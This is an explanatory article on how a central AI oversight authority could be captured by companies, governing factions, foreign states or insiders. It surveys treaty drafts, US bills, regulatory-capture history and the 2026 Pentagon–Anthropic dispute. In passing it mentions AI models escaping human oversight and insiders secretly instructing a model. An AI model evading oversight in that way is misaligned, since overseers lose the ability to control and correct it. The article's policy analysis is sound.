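# Capture of a central AI oversight authority by insiders, factions or foreign states

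## What would a central AI oversight authority control?

A central AI oversight authority is a single national or international body with power to license, monitor, inspect or stop advanced AI work. As of December 2026, no body has all of these powers, but researchers and legislators have drafted several, from a US agency that would approve new models before release to a treaty organisation jointly controlled by the United States and China. Some plans also include a sanctioned developer, the only project legally allowed to build the most capable AI. Supporters hope to prevent catastrophic accidents and an uncontrolled race between companies and states. Apart from cost, the main worry is that a body strong enough to stop any AI project would be worth taking over.

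### Why people propose one

In most industries a careless firm hurts its own customers and neighbours, but people who fear advanced AI think one careless developer could hurt everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong version of this case. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. For treaty purposes, the paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, and nobody can then tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue. If that is still true when AI far surpasses people, the paper argues, a single project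 anywhere could be fatal to humanity. The argument doesn't require certainty, because many experts put the risk of extinction near 10 per cent, and the nuclear industry already takes strict measures against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Developers who accept all this still have a reason to press on, because whoever slows down alone falls behind. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone had paused, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. A joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might have gained a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same plan, describes the race as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from a machine that escapes control, but every state wants the benefits of more capable AI short of that point. A mutual promise would achieve little when each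 side suspects the other of hiding chips, so somebody has to count the chips and inspect the data centres.

The case for national regulators is similar but rests on less apocalyptic premises. On 16 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. ARI (2026) and the other signatories argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies want them to, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

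### What counts as capture

Capture is the lasting diversion of a public body's powers from its stated purpose to the interests of a particular group. A single bribe or bad decision is not capture. Neither is influence that the founders openly wrote into the rules, such as a state holding most of the votes by treaty and using them for the treaty's purpose. Theft is a borderline case. A spy who once copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough chips can then run) has committed espionage but has not captured the authority. A spy service that keeps a source inside for years has captured it, even if no decision ever changes, because the service is using the authority's access to every laboratory for its own ends.

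Four kinds of captor come up in the debate, and they want different things.

- Companies want approval for themselves and obstacles for their competitors. They seldom need to break a law, since a regulator depends on them for information and often for staff.
- A ruling faction is an organised group inside a state, such as a governing party or a security service, that seeks control for itself. Its targets are at home: opponents, critics, firms that have fallen out of favour. It often has lawful control of appointments and budgets already.
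- A member state of an international body wants an advantage over other states. It can work openly, through votes, money and threats to leave, or covertly through its intelligence service. The intelligence service of a country outside the organisation can try the covert route too.
- Insiders are people with authorised access to the systems, staff or decisions of the authority or of the sanctioned developer. A handful of them could act without anybody's vote, for instance by copying a model or giving it secret instructions.

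These kinds of capture overlap in practice. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider, and a governing party may do favours for a company that funds it. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a safeguard against one kind of capture can make another easier. Adding governments to a vote makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it also gives more governments a chance to place spies inside the authority.

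### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft is a full treaty text in fifteen articles, with commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which the authors think could take decades.

The signatory states form a coalition with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy and the budget, approves surprise inspections, and appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It acts only by consensus, so either country can block a new measure, and each can also veto the technical body's decisions. Day to day, the technical body tracks chips, checks what they compute, reviews training runs, and sorts research into permitted and forbidden. When delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change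 the training limits, the size at which chip clusters must be monitored, or the definition of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can estimate the arithmetic. The limits are these:

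- Above 10^24 FLOP, the parties ban training outright. That is slightly below the level of strong models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, they ban further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them, but the parties can still try to prevent large improvements to them.
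- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report a new run in advance, with all of its code and data. US and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list and must hand over copies of the model on request, and the technical body can order a pause.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The parties would also control chips, because these limits would mean little if anyone could train in secret. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips from the US company Nvidia that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared site under monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a training run reaches 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in two years. An owner of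 unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but would find it impractical to reach the ban at 10^24. Governments would register every larger cluster within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer.

Better algorithms would make all of these thresholds less effective. By one estimate cited in the MIRI proposal, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, in a little over four years a training run at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would yield what a run at the ban threshold of 10^24 yielded at the start. The parties would therefore also restrict research into stronger general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training across scattered sites. They could not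 fund, teach or publish the forbidden part of this research. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work.

Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, member states may launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are building superintelligence, and the Council reviews whether each attack complies with the agreement.

Some of the treaty's details give the United States and China a great deal of power. The technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to both governments unfiltered, so a laboratory in any other member country would in effect report to them. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could refuse one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whose monitoring the treaty protects from interference. The paper concedes that governments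 could misuse this system for authoritarian ends, but argues that the present race carries more of that risk.

### Intelsat for AGI

MIRI would stop the most advanced work everywhere, whereas the philosopher William MacAskill would put it in one place. He describes his preferred version of an international project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than a human at any level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model instead of the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat was the international organisation that set up the first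 global network of communications satellites.

Nine founding states would own most of the project proposed in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other states, including China, and large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval for any run of its own above 10^27 FLOP, and would have to let overseers verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. That limit is a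 thousand times higher than the threshold in MIRI's ban.

The United States would run the project from day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that giving other states real influence over only a few decisions makes the plan easier for the United States to accept and less likely to become bureaucratic. The rules for those decisions protect the partners, who also hold parts of the encrypted weights and kill switches that can immediately stop a model or a data centre. The major decisions include which company does the work, what principles the AI must follow, when to release a model, and whether an outside country is "in good standing". Countries in good standing share in the profits and can buy access to the models, while the others lose all AI-related trade.

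A captor of MIRI's technical body would gain other people's secrets and the power to refuse them permission, while a captor of Intelsat for AGI would gain the strongest AI in existence and a legal ban on anyone else catching up. Intelsat for AGI also has a looser stated aim. Its captor could describe almost any use of AI as being "for the benefit of all humanity", whereas MIRI's body exists to prevent superintelligence and would plainly violate that purpose if it helped somebody build one.

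Forethought's note lists concentration of power among the main doubts about the plan, and says that more partners could make secrets harder to keep. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since writing the note. He now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe, and that AI will speed up its own development only modestly. If so, the case for a monopoly is much weaker.

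### Weaker models, and what exists in late 2026

A central authority need not control model weights or off switches. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), an early proposal for a lighter model, describes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation bodies audit a country's air-safety regulator. Each state would supervise its own companies. Member states would enforce certification by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Such an organisation could not read a company's code or stop a training run, but a government that captured it could deny a rival certification and so shut that rival out of member states' markets.

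Governments have so far built less than this. In the United States, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to carry out an accord between the White House and six AI developers. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The force has told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says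 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals before Congress, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
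- The MONITOR Act requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. In the view of Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, which suggests that the present arrangements are less voluntary than they look.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, places government evaluators inside AI companies. It also lets the regulator limit how fast a company's AI gains new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt work almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months.

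On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to settle during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. None of the guardrails gives an international body the power to license or stop anything. Burnham also offered companies and other governments the testing expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported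 that the government puts this agreement ahead of a dedicated British law, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stressed that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

Burnham warned in the same announcement that AI may soon develop with little or no human involvement. Scher and colleagues wrote MIRI's plan for a world in which controlling the training of new models was enough. They warned that once a model can substantially automate AI research, an authority must also control how people run existing models, which requires more invasive monitoring. An authority founded in 2027 would probably need wider powers than the one MIRI drafted in 2025.

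### The powers and their abuse

The plans combine six powers in different proportions, and a captor would rarely need a new one. For example, MIRI's technical body may exempt activities that the Director-General deems safe from the 10^24 limit, subject to the Council's veto. A corrupt Director-General could use the clause that an honest one would use for medical AI to exempt a friend's project. Outsiders would struggle to tell a corrupt exemption from a legitimate one because the authority must keep secret the code, data and test results behind its decisions. No authority has yet held these powers over AI, so the right-hand column below is inferred from what each power would let its holder do.

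| Power | Proper use | What a captor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of training or release | Letting a model go ahead only after tests for danger | Block a rival by refusal or endless delay; exempt a friend |
| Chip tracking | Making sure that nobody trains a dangerous model in secret | Map another state's computing power; hold up chip deliveries to a company or a country |
| Inspection | Checking that developers are doing what they declared | Read a rival's code and data; place spies on inspection teams; harass critics and skip a friend's site |
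| Access to weights | Testing a model's abilities directly | Copy the model and run it in private; pass it to a favoured company or a foreign service |
| Kill switch | Stopping a dangerous model or data centre at once | Cut off a country or an opponent's services, or extract concessions by threatening to |
| Research bans | Keeping dangerous AI from becoming cheap and easy to build | Outlaw a competitor's method; silence researchers; carry on the forbidden work alone |

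## How do regulators come to serve the companies they regulate?

Economists and political scientists have studied capture by companies far more than the other kinds, mostly in American agencies that license airlines, railways, drugs or banks. They have explained how an agency with honest staff and a sensible mandate can end up protecting the industry it oversees. They have also found that people allege capture much more often than they prove it. In 2026 people were making the accusation about AI before Congress had created an AI regulator.

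### Stigler's theory

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers have attached it to his article.

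A state can coerce people in ways that even the largest company cannot, by taxing them or forbidding them to trade. Stigler listed four ways for an industry to profit from that power. It can obtain subsidies, keep new competitors out, suppress substitutes for its product (as butter producers wanted to do with margarine), or get officials to fix prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because a subsidy is worth less to existing companies when newcomers share it. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Stigler thought half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

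The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners had good reason to pay for lobbyists. Voting does little to correct the imbalance. Someone who flies every week and someone who never flies would each have one vote in a ballot on airline policy, and holding a ballot on every such question would cost far too much. So voters elect representatives with wide discretion and have little reason to find out how they use it.

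Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected that if organised interests shaped the limits, states would allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear. He also expected higher limits where roads were better. The data showed all three patterns. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways especially openly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

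He thought that industries get only part of what they want, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, official procedures cause delay, and outsiders get a say. Even so, an essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses.

### How influence reaches the regulator

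Lobbying is the most visible channel. Companies lobby both the agency and the legislature that writes its mandate and sets its budget. Jobs are another channel, because an official who hopes to work in the industry later has a reason not to offend it, and one who came from the industry may already share its outlook.

An agency also needs to know things that only the companies can tell it, such as what a safety measure would cost or how a product failed. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, argued in 1969 that a commission that regulates a single industry is bound to become closely involved in that industry's affairs, which exposes the staff to strong pressure (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2010).

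Expensive rules can protect established companies without any improper influence. The economist Sam Peltzman gave two examples in a lecture summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of business. Such rules may still be worth having, so it is hard to tell a captured agency from a strict one by which companies went bankrupt.

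### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have been too quick to conclude that regulators have been captured. They quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also discuss limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped asking for changes to these limits once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi presumed this was because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may equally have survived because American laws are hard to change, or because the public liked it.

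They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns from the public interest to its own. To prove it, an accuser should do three things:

- State what the public interest is in the case, in terms that evidence or argument could refute.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

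For the public interest, Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that one could use the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but still more good than harm. They conclude that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. They concede that a test requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. It would probably miss more in an AI authority than elsewhere, since outsiders could not read most of the files.

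### An airline board that let nobody in

From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) since its creation, and this remained true until the late 1970s. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to enter the market and granted none. During the AI dispute, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, cited the board's 40 years without a new trunk carrier.

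Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, and in the mid-1970s tickets on busy routes inside California cost roughly half as much as tickets for interstate flights of similar length. Senate hearings in 1975 publicised the gap. Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, told the senators that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's control over routes and fares, over the objections of most established airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

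Carpenter and Moss think that, of all American cases, this one probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even here they find the evidence of the industry's intent and action elusive. The airlines' gains are also uncertain. Because they could not compete on price, they competed with extra flights and better meals, which used up much of the profit.

### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's inspectors

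The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, has long allowed manufacturers' own engineers to perform checks on its behalf because it has never had enough specialists to do everything itself. By the 2010s, when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company selected and managed these engineers. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

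The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure that the relevant FAA officials understood the change. It also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. By then Congress had passed a law giving the agency more say over the people who act on its behalf and penalising companies that interfere with them.

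The FAA was easy to deceive because it depended on Boeing for so much of its knowledge, though a deceived agency is not necessarily a captured one. On Carpenter and Moss's scale, this would count as weak capture at most, because American flying stayed very safe overall. Their scale measures the net effect of regulation, which suits an agency that prevents many separate accidents. But an AI authority whose main purpose is to prevent one irreversible disaster could fail completely through a single lapse of this kind, even if it worked well in every other respect.

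### The railway commission that turned on the railways

Some suspicions of capture have not held up. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly share the railways' views as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

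Olney's prediction was wrong for about two decades. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over maximum rates in 1906 and strengthened it in 1910, and in 1911 the commission refused the general rate increases that the railways wanted. Olney may have been right in the longer run. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had become dependent on the railways, and Stigler found that the number of trucking companies it licensed kept falling despite more than 5,000 applications a year. Congress opened trucking to newcomers in 1980. Legislators under public pressure brought about both the commission's early toughness and the later reforms, so the legislature's ability to change the law may matter as much as the character of the agency.

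### Early evidence about AI companies

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine control of information, seven the status that industry figures enjoy among officials, and seven influence over the media. These are the impressions of a small group and do not establish that company influence changed any policy, but they suggest that looking only for rules that shut out competitors would miss much of the problem.

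Episodes since then fit both patterns. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A company with such access to the president may find it simpler to stop a regulator from being created than to capture one.

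Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its work, and because it enforces laws that Congress passed. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

### The quarrel over Anthropic's proposals

The most heated accusations of 2026 concerned Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside experts, from either a government agency or private organisations licensed by the government, would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable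 risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei acknowledged that companies have sometimes captured the state, naming the East India Company, and wrote that neither companies nor governments could safely have full control of AI. The essay does not discuss Boeing's role in the FAA's checks, although licensed private testers raise a similar question about who selects and pays the inspectors.

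In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to accusations of regulatory capture. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and should stop pretending to need permission, according to Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026).

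By October a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and critics attacked it as either too weak or too broad. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the technology writer Brian Merchant, citing a Politico report, called it a bad joke because the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill also counted any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks expected this threshold to eventually cover start-ups.

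Arithmetic supports Sacks on the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10,000 of them would perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days. At about $2 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price in 2025, the run would cost less than $6 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Many start-ups can raise that much. A $1 million audit would be a serious burden on a $6 million project but trivial for a company that spends billions. Raising the threshold would spare start-ups this burden but also exempt more models from testing.

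The November plan, which Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. It proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development overall. As VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe it in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. Sacks called this obvious "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs while businesses that build small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

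Critics who want more regulation also distrust AI companies' proposals for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. If everyone must slow down together, the company in front keeps its lead. The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business has no need to capture rules that it created.

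Defenders of the plan can answer that its rules would also bind Anthropic, which would have to admit the evaluators, wait out the delays and risk having its own models blocked. Amodei also argued, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only a barrier against competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Anthropic also said publicly that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. All this is decent evidence of sincerity, but sincere advocates can still benefit from the rules they propose, and the small banks that closed after Dodd-Frank would have closed whatever the motives behind the law.

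Nobody has shown capture here by Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic has acted, but Congress has passed nothing, so policy has not changed. Like Olney's letter, the charge is a forecast. Carney's objection does expose a gap in the test, though. If a company helps write an agency's founding law, the agency can favour that company just by following the law, and a comparison of the two would show no diversion. To find out whether an AI regulator favours its sponsors, researchers would have to look at how many new companies apply, how long they wait, and how many get approval.

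### Why AI regulation may be easier to capture

An airline regulator in the 1970s dealt with about ten major carriers and hundreds of smaller ones, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI laboratories. Five companies can agree on a common position far more easily than hundreds can, and a regulator that depends on the cooperation of each will hesitate to antagonise any of them. But the institute suggests that with so few laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

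Lack of capacity is a bigger problem. The institute reviewed a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to examine models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. A company could therefore benefit from an underfunded regulator without influencing its decisions. Few people are qualified to do the tests, and the AI laboratories are their obvious employers.

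Evaluators placed inside the laboratories would have a much better view than the FAA had of the MAX, and unlike Boeing's engineers, they would not be on the developer's staff. They would still need the company's permission or a legal right of access, and somebody would have to pay them. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between bank supervisors and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties. An evaluator without such backing can report a problem but cannot make anyone fix it, and a company that dislikes the report may be able to choose a different evaluator.

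These problems would be most severe if only one company were allowed to develop frontier AI. The partner governments in Forethought's project could in principle replace the company they had chosen, but the ban on frontier training elsewhere would leave its competitors further behind each year, until no other company could take over. The developer would also be the only source of information about what the most advanced AI can do.

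The airline board lost its argument partly because Californian airlines outside its control were selling tickets at half the price. Under a monopoly on frontier AI, there would be no outside company to compare with, and no competitor with the knowledge or motive to complain about a lax test. The overseers would have to hire from the developer or train their own experts without access to comparable systems, and any who wanted to keep working on the most advanced models would have only one possible employer.

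## How can a government turn AI oversight against its opponents?

A governing party can influence a regulator more directly than companies can, because it appoints the heads of most agencies and decides which cases matter. In 2026 the Trump administration used two national security powers against Anthropic and brought the government's AI testing centre closer to the White House. Critics considered all three moves political, while the administration cited military readiness, cybersecurity and better coordination.

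### How safety powers become weapons

Suppose a law lets officials block any AI model that poses an "unacceptable risk" but doesn't define the term. Every advanced model can help a hacker a little, so officials could find grounds to block any of them. They could then block a critic's model and leave their friends' models alone. Each decision would look defensible on its own, because the abuse lies in which models they choose to block.

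An AI authority can't avoid all secrecy, and secrecy makes its choice of targets harder to check. A company can't correct a mistake in the evidence against it if it isn't shown that evidence.

Emergency powers let officials act against a company before they have to justify the decision. Customers can leave within days, while a lawsuit takes months, so an official who mainly wants to hurt the company may not mind eventually losing in court. Punishing one company may also be enough to discourage the rest of the industry from speaking out.

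Control over appointments matters because a government needs officials who will carry out its orders. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe, with the Treasury secretary's backing. Nixon had appointed both men, and could have appointed people more willing to comply.

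The same tools can reward friends, for instance with the contract that a critic has just lost.

An honest but clumsy safety decision can look much like a politically motivated one from outside. Carpenter and Moss's test for corporate capture requires proof of intent, and here a government may leave better evidence than a company would, since politicians often explain their decisions in public. It helps to compare the reasons officials gave at the time with those they later gave in court, and the treatment of one company with that of similar companies.

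### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

The first dispute was over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

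On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

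Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump denounced Anthropic on social media as a radical left company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Agencies with no military role, including the one that supervises housing finance, began cutting it off the same day. A four-page memo dated 2 March and a formal designation dated 3 March followed the next week.

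Congress had created this power in 2010 for a different problem, the risk that an adversary might sabotage military computer systems or plant hidden functions in them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, but not forbid military contractors from doing other business with that supplier.

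Still, the Pentagon had a serious argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, reasoned that an AI model is a black box, and that a supplier who disapproved of an operation might disable the model or quietly alter its behaviour. Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to go beyond the two restrictions. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

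Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, three appeals judges declined on 8 April to suspend a separate label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and so sped up the case. But they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the label on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

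Lin's final judgment, on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before putting it into service. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only its distrust of the company, which Michael's memo had partly blamed on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

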